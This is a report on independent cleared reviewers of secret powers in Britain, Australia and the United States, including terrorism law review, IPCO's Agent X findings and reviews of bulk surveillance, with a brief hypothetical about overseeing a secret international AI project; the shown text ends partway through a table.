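# Independent cleared reviewers of secret powers, and whether a secret international AI project could have one

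## Secret powers and the reason for a cleared reviewer

A cleared reviewer is an outside person or body who has clearance to see a secret agency's secrets and reports on what the agency does. Britain has appointed such reviewers since the 1970s, many of them senior lawyers and judges. They have examined terrorism law, the interception of communications and the handling of informants. Australia has an office modelled on a British one, and the United States has a partly comparable board. The arrangement exists because some state powers stop working once the state describes them in public, but voters and courts cannot judge powers that are kept secret from them.

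Three British bodies come up throughout this report. MI5, officially the Security Service, protects the country against threats to national security and works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) intercepts communications, chiefly for foreign intelligence. It grew out of the code-breaking school that worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is an independent judicial body that hears complaints against MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6, and gives redress to people whom public authorities have unlawfully spied on.

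### What the public cannot check

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* gives a simple case of necessary secrecy, a police operation against a local mafia. If the state announces the date, the mafiosi hide and the raid finds nobody, yet few people would conclude from this that the raid was unjust. The police cannot publish the date, but a parliament can publish and debate the rule that allows such raids. Particular operations can then stay secret while the rules are debated openly, provided that somebody checks that officials keep secrets only on the agreed grounds.

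That proviso is hard to meet, as the argument over GCHQ showed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the American National Security Agency, leaked documents about bulk interception, the collection of communications from many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Critics called it intrusive and ineffective. In the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security Inquiry Public Evidence Session 8* (2014), committee member Julian Lewis put it to David Omand, a former top official at the Home Office, that enemies could learn from any published examples of attacks that bulk interception had prevented, but if the agencies published nothing, critics could go on saying there was little evidence.

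Omand cited the use of communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and where) in criminal cases. Lewis replied, on the critics' behalf, that the police already suspected the person in many of those cases, so the figures were little evidence about bulk collection. Omand then argued that GCHQ takes the largest part of the intelligence budget, and that the other agencies would ask for the money if they thought its bulk work was a waste. That inference is reasonable, but an outsider cannot test it. Omand allowed that anonymised examples might help, though each one would lead to questions about the next. The committee's chair said the public "want some basis on which they can accept those assurances".

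Opinion polls do not provide that basis. Omand, in *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament* (2015), cites a January 2014 poll in which 71% of British adults wanted the government to prioritise reducing the threat from terrorists and serious criminals, even if this eroded privacy. He concludes that the public has confidence in the system. But the poll measured what people want the state to do, not whether they have grounds to believe that it keeps to its rules.

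Courts have met the same obstacle. Tomkins (2014), in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, recounts a wartime case about a submarine that had sunk during tests, killing 99 people. The families sued the manufacturer for negligent design, and the Admiralty certified that the plans had to stay secret. In 1942 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that judges had to accept such a certificate. The families' claim went ahead without the plans and failed. Since 1968 English judges have been able to inspect such documents privately and weigh the harm of disclosure against the harm of withholding them. The families in such a case might still never see the evidence.

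### The stand-in and what it leaves to trust

An agency can account for its actions to someone inside what Gaskarth (2020), in *Secrets and Spies*, calls the "ring of secrecy". The cleared reviewer is an outsider whom the state lets into that ring. The agency opens its files and lets the reviewer question its staff. The reviewer reaches a judgement and writes a report, officials check the text for secrets, and the public reads what remains. Readers don't get the evidence they would need to reach their own conclusion, but they get the conclusion of someone they have reason to believe.

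Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, said in 1984 that the government wanted a reviewer "whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions", because it would not publish some of the information behind them. David Anderson, a barrister who was then the reviewer of terrorism laws, quotes the remark in *A Question of Trust* (2015). He still considered respected independent overseers vital, but argued that people now expect verification where they once accepted reputation, so "trust by proxy is not enough" without clear law, fair procedures and openness. The Independent Surveillance Review, whose panel included former agency chiefs and a campaigning journalist, came to a similar view the same year. Its panel reasoned that because agencies cannot work in the open, the bodies that oversee them must be highly transparent. It seems to follow that a reviewer should publish how an inquiry went,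 including whom it questioned and what it asked for, even where the answers stay secret.

No matter how open the method is, readers of the published report must still trust that the reviewer saw everything relevant, understood it and was free to speak, and that nobody edited out the reviewer's findings.

A reviewer relies heavily on the agency to show it everything, because the agency knows what it holds. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects MI5, learned this in the case of an MI5 informant called Agent X. In IPCO's *Agent X Progress update*, from December 2025, the commissioner told the Attorney General that relevant material was still turning up more than three years after inspectors first looked at the case, which he called "surprising".

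Reviewers who can understand secret powers are hard to recruit. When Anderson reviewed the bulk powers of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2016, the team could include only people who already held high-level clearance (Anderson, 2017, *Shades of Independent Review*). One of them was a consultant with detailed knowledge of GCHQ's secret systems. Few outsiders can have both the expertise and the clearance, and those who do may well have worked with the people under review.

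A reviewer may be less free to speak even without direct pressure. *Too Many Secrets* (Bellaby, 2019) argues that when the state brings overseers into its secrets, it also removes them from the public scrutiny that should keep them honest. Among those who share the secrets, a habit of putting security first can override the public's claim to know. Bellaby proposes that agencies justify their secrets to an independent body of experts and representatives of society. That body would presumably have to see the secrets too, so the proposal would change who reviews them for the public, but the public would still depend on a reviewer.

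The clearest example of silence through editing comes from Anderson's own time in office. In September 2014 the leaders of a divided coalition government asked him whether ministers should regain the power to move terrorism suspects away from their home areas. Six days later he delivered a report that answered with a qualified yes. Parliament restored the power, and its human rights committee, which had consistently opposed it, reluctantly accepted his judgement that the threat had changed. But the Home Office would not publish even a redacted version of the report. Anderson calls this regrettable, partly because a reviewer may need to show that the advice rested on evidence and was politically neutral.

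### The terms

Security clearance is a government's decision, after checks on a person's background, to let that person see secrets up to a certain level. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* sets out questions about money, family, foreign connections and private matters that someone could use to threaten the applicant. A reviewer who will often read TOP SECRET files without supervision needs Developed Vetting, for which an investigator interviews the applicant and the applicant's referees. The government's guidance *National security vetting* also lists a search of MI5's records, so MI5 holds some of the information used to decide whether to clear its overseers.

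Open material and reports can be published, while only people with clearance may see closed ones. In the Agent X inquiry, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), ministers and judges received a closed report on 6 July 2026 and the government received an open version two days later. The public could read the open version from 16 July, after a wait for the Prime Minister's decision to direct publication (IPCO, 2026). Courts divide their judgments in the same way, and Tomkins noted in 2014 that outsiders did not know how many closed judgments existed.

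Redaction means removing secret passages from a report before publication. A published report might state that an agency kept a man's messages for too long, with his name blacked out.

"Neither confirm nor deny", or NCND, is the British policy of refusing to say whether a person is an informant or an operation exists. According to Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), the reasoning is that either answer may damage national security. If an agency denied every false rumour, its silence would confirm the true ones, so it has to refuse every time. When a woman known as Beth brought a claim against MI5 over her former partner, Agent X, the policy kept key evidence from her, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*. The American equivalent is the "Glomar response", in which an agency declines to say whether a document exists.

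The duty of candour requires a public body to tell a court or overseer the whole relevant truth, including what harms its own case. The duty still applies to secret matters, because a judge can hear sensitive facts in closed session. MI5 broke it in the Agent X case by telling judges that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are, when one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that Agent X was an informant. Every form of review in Britain depends on this duty, since no outsider can search an agency's files as well as the agency can. Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner, said that failings of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

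Originator control is the rule that a state may not pass on secret information received from another state without that state's consent. In 2010, the Foreign Secretary relied on this rule in the Court of Appeal when he tried to keep secret a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. Because of the rule, the government that appointed a reviewer may have no right to release part of what the reviewer has read.

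### Four different jobs

The word "oversight" covers at least four different jobs. Suppose MI5 wants to read the messages of a man it suspects of planning an attack.

Someone who reviews the law asks whether agencies should have such a power and how well it works across all the cases where they use it. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation does this for terrorism law, in reports that ministers lay before Parliament, but cannot investigate a particular incident or put it right. If the suspect wanted to complain that MI5 had read his messages unlawfully, he would go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal instead.

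Before MI5 reads any messages, a minister must sign a warrant. Except in urgent cases, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must also approve the warrant before it takes effect. The judge decides on a single application, written by the government's side, before anyone knows what the messages contain.

IPCO's inspectors read the files afterwards to check whether MI5 stayed within the warrant and handled the messages properly. They can look for patterns across many operations, but by then the intrusion has happened. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Oversight and where we fit in* explains that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is responsible for both approval and inspection, which may be one reason people confuse the two.

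The fourth job arises if the government uses what it learned against the man in court, perhaps to deport him, and will not let him see the evidence. A special advocate, a cleared barrister who is not the man's own lawyer, then argues for his interests in the closed part of the hearing. The advocate presses the government to disclose more and disputes the evidence it withholds, but can hardly communicate with the man after seeing the closed material. The advocate does not report to the public and takes the man's side, whereas reviewers, commissioners and inspectors are supposed to be impartial.

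Good results in one job are weak evidence of good results in the others. A reviewer may rightly find a law fair and useful while an agency is breaking it, and a judge may approve a warrant on an application that leaves out an awkward fact. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee addresses the same problem differently, by letting serving politicians into the ring of secrecy. Omand told its members that they can "eyeball" the heads of the agencies there and judge their integrity.

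The problem would be harder if several states built advanced AI together in secret. No public evidence shows that such a project exists. If one did, its members would want to hide its methods and weaknesses from rivals, while their citizens would want to know whether it was safe and under lawful control. A trusted reviewer who had full access and published redacted conclusions might satisfy both, but any member state might invoke originator control to keep its own secrets out of the report.

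## The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a part-time lawyer who reads secret files in a room at the Home Office and reports each year on how ministers and the police have used terrorism law. Anderson (2014), in *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, attributes the post's strength to three features that are each ordinary on their own. The reviewer is an outsider, has unrestricted access to secret documents and staff, and promptly publishes conclusions whether or not they please the government. Because the reviewer has seen the same secret material as ministers, they can no longer answer the reviewer's criticism with "If you had seen what I have seen".

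### From emergency law to a permanent post

In November 1974 bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism Act. It banned the IRA, widened police powers of arrest and let ministers use an "exclusion order" to confine a person to Great Britain or to Northern Ireland. Parliament had to renew the temporary Act every six months, and from 1976 every year, without being able to see how officials used it. Anderson explained in the International Bar Association's *David Anderson QC* that members of Parliament had no clearance and wanted somebody they trusted to look on their behalf.

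In December 1977 the government gave the task to Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister. His terms of reference required him to accept the continuing need for such laws, so he could judge how they worked but not whether they should exist. After his 1978 report the government shortened detention at ports and began to publish quarterly statistics. It kept the offence of withholding information about terrorism, which he had wanted to lapse in Great Britain.

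Earl Jellicoe, a Conservative, followed in 1983 and complained that the yearly renewal debates were perfunctory. The government responded by making independent review annual from 1984. The reviewers of the next 16 years sometimes disagreed. Viscount Colville recommended in 1987 that exclusion orders should lapse, but his successor, John Rowe, defended them, even after a new Home Secretary indicated that he wanted to drop them.

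The *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) made terrorism law permanent. It required the minister to report to Parliament on the Act every year but did not mention an independent reviewer. Lord Carlile, a former Liberal Democrat MP, nevertheless took on the role after officials approached him on the morning of 11 September 2001. The first statutory appointment came in 2005 and was to review control orders, which restricted suspects whom the state could neither prosecute nor deport. Since 2006 the main legal basis for the role has been the *Terrorism Act 2006, Section 36* (2006), which requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer, who must report at least once a year.

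Anderson succeeded Carlile in 2011, and Max Hill and then Jonathan Hall followed him. In February 2024 Hall also became the first Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation. That role covers certain powers to question people at ports, as well as the related offences and powers in the National Security Act 2023, which deals with espionage, foreign interference and similar activity. The Home Office's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025) records that Parliament received his first report in that role on 16 December 2025. Rupert Jones, a former judge who had also sat on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, took over both posts on 23 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026).

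### Access without a power to compel

The Independent Reviewer's website sets out the working arrangements. The Home Office pays a standard daily rate with no pension, while the Treasury and the Foreign Office pay for work on sanctions. An appointment lasts three years and ministers can renew it for three more, though Hall served for seven and a half. The Home Office provides a room for reading and storing secret papers, and its officials help arrange trips and meetings. The reviewer has a very high level of clearance. The post comes with no staff, but Clive Walker, a law professor, has advised successive reviewers since 2011, and Hall sometimes paid fellow barristers for help.

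The reviewer may examine a single event, either at a minister's request or on the reviewer's own initiative. In 2023, for example, Hall reported on how police had used terrorism powers against Ernest Moret at St Pancras station. The reviewer can criticise the police in such a report, but cannot overturn a decision, award compensation or give any other redress.

Section 36 gives the reviewer no power to summon a witness or demand a document, and no right of access to secret files. Hall confirmed this in a November 2022 debate, reproduced in the Inner Temple's *Is it Better to Review or Monitor Terror Laws?*. He said that if officials refused him a document, he could only ask them how Parliament or the media would react if they found out. He added that he had not had any problems.

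Anderson came close to using that threat in 2012. The government wanted to extend closed material procedures, in which a court considers evidence that one side may not see, to more civil cases. It argued that some claims could not be tried fairly otherwise. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had no access to the secret cases, asked Anderson whether this was true. His first briefings contained too little for him to judge. He told the committee so in public, adding that he did not know whether officials were being overcautious or lacked the evidence. The government then let him read everything in seven cases and question the barristers in them. He concluded that a small number of claims did need such a procedure.

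The threat worked there partly because ministers needed his support to get a bill through Parliament. A reviewer investigating something ministers preferred to leave alone would have less leverage. The absence of complaints isn't much comfort either, because a reviewer may never learn what an agency has withheld.

### The Australian alternative

Australia modelled its Independent National Security Legislation Monitor on the British reviewer but gave the office a full statute in 2010. The *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* has separate provisions on hearings, summonses, evidence on oath, documents, offences and staff. Anderson notes that a person who ignores a summons or withholds a requested document can go to prison for up to six months.

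| | British reviewer | Australian Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Mainly one section of an Act | An Act of its own |
| Access to evidence | By convention | Power to summon people and demand documents |
| Hearings | Informal meetings | Public and private hearings |
| Help | A room, an adviser, no staff | Staff and premises |
| Deadline for publication | No fixed number of days | 14 days, according to a former Monitor |
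| Comment on bills | Frequent under Hall | Outside the role |

James Renwick, the Monitor from 2017 to 2020, argued for the Australian model in the 2022 debate, warning that conventions sometimes fail when people most need them. When one agency head suggested that he might not hand over everything Renwick was entitled to, Renwick offered him "the comfort of a subpoena", and the man replied that his agency always obeyed the law. Renwick did not report needing to issue one in that dispute, so having the power seems to have been enough.

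Hall answered at more length in Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws*. He thinks that if his powers were written into law, the government would be tempted to write in limits on his remit too, and officials who now share papers freely might start waiting for a formal demand. He cites the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has statutory powers but still complained of poor cooperation from the agencies, as evidence that powers do not guarantee help. The example is a fair warning against relying on statute alone, but it does not show that the committee would have done better without its powers. Parliament could give the reviewer a power of last resort and still let officials share papers informally.

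A power to compel evidence also cannot make a government act on the findings. In 2013 the first Monitor complained of "no apparent response" to any of the 21 recommendations he had made the year before. In March 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish the office, but the office survived (Blackbourn 2021, in *National Security and the Law*).

The two offices also produce different things. Hall wrote about 200 pages a year on all of British terrorism law and published notes on bills while Parliament was debating them. Hall said the Monitor's annual reports had shrunk to 20 or 30 pages, and that the Monitor's main work was deep inquiries into single subjects, such as Renwick's on access to encrypted communications. Renwick replied that commenting on bills would have left him no time for anything else, because Australia passes so many.

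### From draft to Parliament

The British reviewer starts work on a report by reading and making visits. Anderson spent about a day a week in the Home Office room, and more when a report was due. He questioned the government's threat analysts, and by 2014 he had watched port checks at 15 airports, seaports and railway terminals. He also met people the police had stopped, arrested or imprisoned. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) describes using statistics and press reports of disputed cases as starting points for questions. Since 2019 he had attended almost every meeting of the official group that advises on which organisations to ban.

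The reviewer then writes the report alone. Hall delivered a draft to the Home Secretary each November for "security and fact checking". After the check, the Home Secretary formally presents the report to Parliament, and the government publishes it online.

Section 36 gives the minister no power to cut the text. She "must lay a copy" of the report before Parliament, and can hold it back only if publication might prejudice criminal proceedings, a condition Parliament added in 2012. The security check therefore depends on practice. It presumably works because a reviewer does not want to publish secrets and might break secrecy laws by doing so. The duty to lay a report covers only those made under section 36, not other advice a minister may request. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's reports follow a different rule, which gives the Prime Minister a role.

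Ministers can still delay publishing a report, because section 36 sets no fixed number of days. Anderson's reports appeared within three to six weeks of delivery. By 2023 Hall described three to four months as usual, and the waits then grew longer. The report on 2023 reached Parliament on 15 July 2025, according to the Home Secretary's statement *Terrorism Legislation* (Mahmood, 2025). If Hall delivered it the previous November, as was his habit, the Home Office had it for about eight months. The government replied on 11 December 2025, 149 days after publication and almost two years after the end of the year it covered.

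Hall thought a wait had one advantage, because it let officials and the police get used to a recommendation before they had to answer it in public. Renwick suspected that British governments weakened reports by holding them back until a reply was ready. The government did not do this with the report on 2023, since its reply came five months later. Section 36 does not require a reply. The Home Office once took nine months to send a nine-page reply to a 140-page report by Anderson, and 14 months to answer his report of September 2015.

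The report on 2023 contained ten recommendations. The Home Secretary accepted seven, partly accepted two and refused one (Mahmood 2025, *Response to the 2023 annual report*). In the refused recommendation, Hall asked the government to stop imposing new Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs), the restrictions that replaced control orders, until the suspect had confirmed funding for a lawyer. Mahmood answered that protecting the public could not wait for a decision on legal aid, but promised an internal review of past cases.

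Although seven out of ten recommendations were accepted, several of those required little action. One was that she meet two other ministers to discuss humanitarian aid. In response to another, about statistics on police searches, officials would begin collecting the figures and hoped to publish them later. Other proposals take years to produce results. In his report on 2021, Hall suggested a new court order to divert children from terrorism, and the government was taking a version of it through Parliament in 2025.

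### How a reviewer has influence

Anderson had already argued that counting recommendations is a poor way to judge the post. A reviewer may find that a law works and recommend nothing. He made some proposals that he fully expected to be refused, such as bail for people arrested under the Terrorism Act. Officials also sometimes changed more than they admitted on paper.

By his account, the government often simply follows the reviewer's advice on technical matters. The Treasury carried out all 12 of his recommendations on the procedure for freezing suspects' assets. Some advice never becomes public, such as comments on a draft code of practice or a conversation with a minister about one clause of a bill. When the subject is politically contested, the reviewer depends on committees, campaigners, judges and journalists to put pressure on the government.

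The bill on closed material procedures shows how this works. Anderson helped the government by confirming that it needed the procedure, but he argued that judges should decide when to use it. The human rights committee agreed, the opposition supported amendments, and the government gave way after some defeats. During the debates, 31 members of the two Houses referred to his evidence 87 times. About half of the references concerned his conclusions on classified matters, which Parliament had no other way to check.

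Events sometimes draw more attention to a power than the reviewer's arguments do. Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let police hold travellers at ports for up to nine hours without suspecting them of anything. Anderson called for a public consultation in two successive reports, and he also disclosed that police claimed the right to copy the contents of travellers' phones. The Home Secretary eventually consulted, but only on six modest changes. Then, in August 2013, police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, who they thought might be carrying documents from Edward Snowden's leak. Broadcasters called on Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day, and two parliamentary committees took up the larger questions. Because of Anderson's earlier work, the facts were already available when politicians finally wanted them.

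Anderson wrote that review can be a searchlight, but that it can also be "a veil" that protects a power from other kinds of scrutiny. He saw this danger in a 2011 case, in which a judge refused to let a traveller challenge Schedule 7, partly because Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed the need for it.

### A new power against state-linked bodies

The Home Office says a recommendation by Hall led to its power to designate hostile bodies linked to foreign states. The power resembles proscription, which bans a terrorist organisation and makes it a crime to belong to it or invite support for it. Politicians had long argued about whether to proscribe the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is part of the Iranian state.

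In *Legislation to Address State-Based Security Threats to the United Kingdom* (2025), his report as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, Hall concluded that the Terrorism Act 2000 could not be used in this way. He argued that if its definition of terrorism covered states, American soldiers fighting Islamic State would be committing terrorism, and so would French police breaking up a riot. Banning a foreign force would also make every conscript in it a criminal for belonging to a banned group. He reasoned that Parliament cannot have meant this, so the Act must not apply to state bodies. He acknowledged that no court had decided the point and listed counterarguments from his adviser, Walker, including that the definition does not expressly exclude states.

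Hall therefore recommended a new power under the National Security Act, for use against foreign intelligence services and bodies such as the Revolutionary Guard. In a statement published by the UK government, the Home Secretary promised the Commons that she would take his recommendations forward. The National Security (State Threats) Bill became law on 8 July 2026 (Defence Online, 2026). The first three bodies chosen for designation were the Revolutionary Guard, the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right, and Russia's GRU Volunteer Corps (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Security Minister relating to designation of state threats*, 2026).

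But the UK government's impact assessment traces this process to a manifesto promise before the 2024 election to treat state threats in the same way as terrorism. The Home Secretary of the day then commissioned Hall's review, in which he explained why the existing law was inadequate and designed a substitute. Anderson had likewise attributed the loosening of terrorism laws between 2010 and 2012 mainly to the election promises of the two governing parties.

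The government also went further than Hall's proposal by including proxies that are not state bodies. *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026), which the Independent Reviewer of State Threat Legislation wrote while the bill was before Parliament, supported the aim of a new offence of receiving a benefit from a designated body but examined how it could affect aid agencies and peace negotiators. The reviewer called for amendments. The Society of Editors noted Anderson's warning that the bill could expose journalists in dangerous countries to prosecution. A reviewer who proposes a power does not control the form in which Parliament passes it, and Hall's successor must now review how ministers use this one.

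### Palestine Action and damage to property

Ministers proscribed the protest group Palestine Action in July 2025, and Hall analysed the law afterwards. Members of the group had broken into the air base at RAF Brize Norton the month before and damaged aircraft. The ban drew attention to a little-noticed part of the legal definition of terrorism. "Serious damage to property" can count as terrorism even if the attackers neither hurt nor threaten anybody, provided that they have a political or similar cause and aim to influence a government or intimidate the public.

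In his annual report, published in April 2026, Hall found that no court had settled what the phrase means. In ordinary criminal law, damage includes water-soluble paint on a pavement. If the same meaning applies to terrorism, a group might meet the definition by pouring paint very slowly over a work of art, so long as the damage was serious. It is unclear how to measure seriousness. A court might consider the cost of repairs, lost business, the danger to people nearby or the target's importance to national security.

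Hall still called it "unthinkable" to remove property damage from the definition. Carlile had pointed out in 2007 that terrorists could bomb empty schools at weekends or cut off a city's gas and electricity. Hall added that guards, police and owners may get hurt trying to protect a building, so attacks on property alone are rarer than they sound. He did doubt that the rule should be so broad, and gave Parliament several options for narrowing it. It could require a risk to life, violence or explosives, a link to national security, or damage serious enough to carry a long prison sentence. It could also exempt protest that endangers nobody.

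The National (2025) reported a similar proposal from an independent commission on counter-terrorism law, which recommended in November 2025 that property damage should count as terrorism only if it caused serious risk to life, national security or public safety, or involved arson, explosives or firearms. The reviewer's distinctive contribution was a detailed legal analysis that the Home Secretary had to put before Parliament, even though it raised doubts about the definition behind her department's ban. But Hall set out options rather than a firm recommendation, so ministers had little that they were obliged to accept or refuse. He also left the ban itself, and the arrests of people who held signs supporting the group, to the following year's report because court cases were pending. Police began enforcing the ban at once, so a yearly review could check it only slowly.

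He did comment straight away on a related proposal, an amendment that would have let ministers restrict "extreme criminal protest groups" that fell below the terrorism threshold. He warned that the overlap with proscription was unclear and doubted that such strong offences suited groups that did not threaten national security (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026).

### Appointment, pay and public opinions

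The Home Secretary chooses the reviewer, and the department under review sets and pays the fee. Anderson has said that three Home Office officials got into his chambers by pretending to want legal advice, then offered him the job. He called the method indefensible. Since 2013, ministers have picked from a list of suitable candidates that a panel draws up after an open competition. The government alone still decides whether to reappoint a reviewer, which could give one who wants a second term a reason to soften criticism. An early comparison of Britain and Australia, The Conversation's *Who's watching counter-terrorism laws in Australia?*, judged that truly independent review had proved harder to achieve in Britain.

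Anderson and Hall both reply that a practising barrister has another career and so does not need the government's approval. Anderson was acting for an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden when officials approached him, and they did not seem to mind. For the same reason, he opposed making the post full-time. The argument has weakened as the work has grown. Hall wrote that the second role and three extra reports in early 2025 had limited his practice. The Home Office introduced Jones as a former judge and mentioned no current practice, so the argument may apply even less to him.

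Hall's public statements also led the journalist Owen Jones (2026) to question his impartiality. In *The UK's Terror Watchdog Wanted to Ban Palestine Demos*, Jones wrote that Hall had called for a ban on pro-Palestinian demonstrations and had accused human rights organisations of tolerating violence. In *The Lessons of Bondi Beach* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026), Hall described some of the demonstrations as "not protest worth protecting". *Palestine Action arrests necessary to deny it 'oxygen of publicity'* (Tahir, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he defended the arrest of the group's supporters as necessary to deny it publicity.

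Hall defends his media work by arguing that a reviewer who has to explain himself on phone-in programmes is less likely to become complacent or adopt the outlook of the institutions he reviews. He wants to show his "workings". His record is also more mixed than his critics suggest. The Jewish Chronicle's *Government advisor on terrorism backs proscription of Palestine Action* quotes him recalling that in 2023 he publicly opposed extending terrorism law to deal with Gaza protests. In the April 2026 report he worried that police might arrest people merely for holding a sign against the ban, and insisted that it must be lawful to disagree with the Home Secretary.

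This is good evidence that he did not simply take the government's side. But he had endorsed the arrests in public before he reviewed them, so a protester had some reason to wonder whether the review would be open-minded. Anderson also gave interviews, but he briefed journalists by referring them to his own reports and other public material. Rupert Jones could return to that practice without a change in the law, since section 36 contains no rule on what a reviewer may say in public.

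## Two reviews of whether bulk surveillance works

Julian Lewis and David Omand could not settle in public whether GCHQ's bulk collection was worth having, because the evidence was secret. Two cleared reviews have tried to answer similar questions from the secret files. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent American federal agency that checks whether counter-terrorism measures respect people's rights. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined the National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected the telephone records of most Americans, and found that it had shown "minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) examined four bulk powers of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and found a "proven operational case" for three of them.

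One of those three powers covers much the same kind of data as the American programme, yet reviewers who had read the secret files reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether collecting it in bulk works.

### A record of nearly every call

Certain American telephone companies sent the NSA daily records of who called whom, when and for how long. The records did not include what people said, or subscribers' names. The collection began on the President's authority soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

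An analyst could search the records only after a designated official found reasonable grounds to suspect that a number was associated with terrorism. The search returned that number's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, then one more round of contacts. In PCLOB's example, every number has 75 contacts, so the first step gives 75 numbers, the second 5,625, and the third more than 400,000.

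The FBI could already ask a telephone company for a suspect's records. Bulk collection had three advantages over such requests. The NSA could get an answer almost at once, whereas a request might take days. It kept records for five years, while companies had to keep them for only 18 months. It could also see indirect connections that an investigator might never have thought to ask about. The Board spent much of its inquiry examining whether any of these advantages had changed the outcome of a real case.

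The Board had five members from both parties, only one of them full-time. One member, Rachel Brand, described its staff as "tiny". After Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013, 13 senators asked the Board to investigate. Its members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, read secret court opinions and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. For technical help, they held a public workshop with outside technologists. The Board reported that the agencies cooperated fully. But it asked the Attorney General to start sending it the surveillance reports and court decisions that committees of Congress already received, so its routine access was probably narrower than its access for this inquiry.

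### Twelve success stories

After the leak, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counter-terrorism cases in which one of two programmes had "contributed to a success story". One programme collected telephone records. The other, under a law known as Section 702, collects the content of messages to and from foreigners abroad. Telephone records had played a part in 12 of the cases, and the Board examined all 12. It sorted them into seven categories by how the records had helped, and a case could fall into more than one.

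| What the records might do | Cases | The Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 | Saved effort, but where there was no threat to the United States |
| Add or confirm details about known suspects or plots | 7 | Nearly always repeated what the FBI had learned by other means |
| Rank leads quickly in an emergency | 4 | Did not help to stop an attack |
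| Identify an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
| Reveal that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | No known case |
| Discover a plot | 0 | No known case |
| Disrupt a plot | 0 | No known case |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, and the Board traced how investigators had uncovered it. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States asked him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he learned that he was under surveillance and abandoned the plan. The telephone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown number belonging to an accomplice. The FBI had already connected that man to the plot by other means and did not arrest him until months later,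 so getting the number quickly made no apparent difference.

The strongest case involved four people convicted in 2013 of funding the terrorist group al-Shabaab. In 2007 the NSA had told the FBI about an indirect link between a phone number in San Diego and one in Somalia associated with the group. The San Diego number belonged to Basaaly Moalin, one of the four, whom the FBI had investigated some years before and dropped. The Board thought the FBI might well have noticed the number anyway, because it was already linked to open investigations. It conceded that ordinary methods might have been slower, or less likely to find the connection.

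The Board also looked beyond the agencies' list. Officials argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The Board answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for records of its calls. Other officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even without a fire. The Board replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square.

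Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended that the government end it. Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented on both points, though they supported tighter limits. Brand argued that the programme's value might not become clear until the next large plot, when analysts would need old records within minutes. Cook thought her colleagues gave too much weight to thwarted attacks and too little to sorting leads, checking other intelligence and ruling out threats.

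Neither of them named a plot that the records had stopped, and Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme in its existing form justified the risks to privacy. The members seem to have disagreed more about how to weigh the evidence than about what it contained.

### Four British powers

Anderson's review began as a political concession. The Investigatory Powers Bill, before Parliament in 2016, set out the agencies' bulk powers in detail. According to Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group, the government appointed Anderson to review them after pressure from campaigners, the opposition and a parliamentary committee. Liberty cautiously welcomed the decision. Anderson delivered his report two months after the government published his terms of reference.

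He had more specialist help than the American Board. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, his technical adviser was Robert Nowill, GCHQ's former director of technology and engineering, and his investigatory adviser was Gordon Meldrum, a former director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. The team, which also had legal expertise, examined about 60 detailed case studies from the three agencies and the related intelligence reports. It also read internal documents in which officials discussed how useful the powers were, and questioned about 85 intelligence officials.

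Anderson had to decide whether there was an operational case for each power and how strong it was. He also considered whether other methods could have achieved the same results. His terms of reference did not cover whether the bill's safeguards were adequate or whether the powers were proportionate, meaning that their benefits justified the intrusion. Ministers said those were matters for Parliament.

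| Power | What it lets the agencies do | Operational case |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collect communications in transit | Proven |
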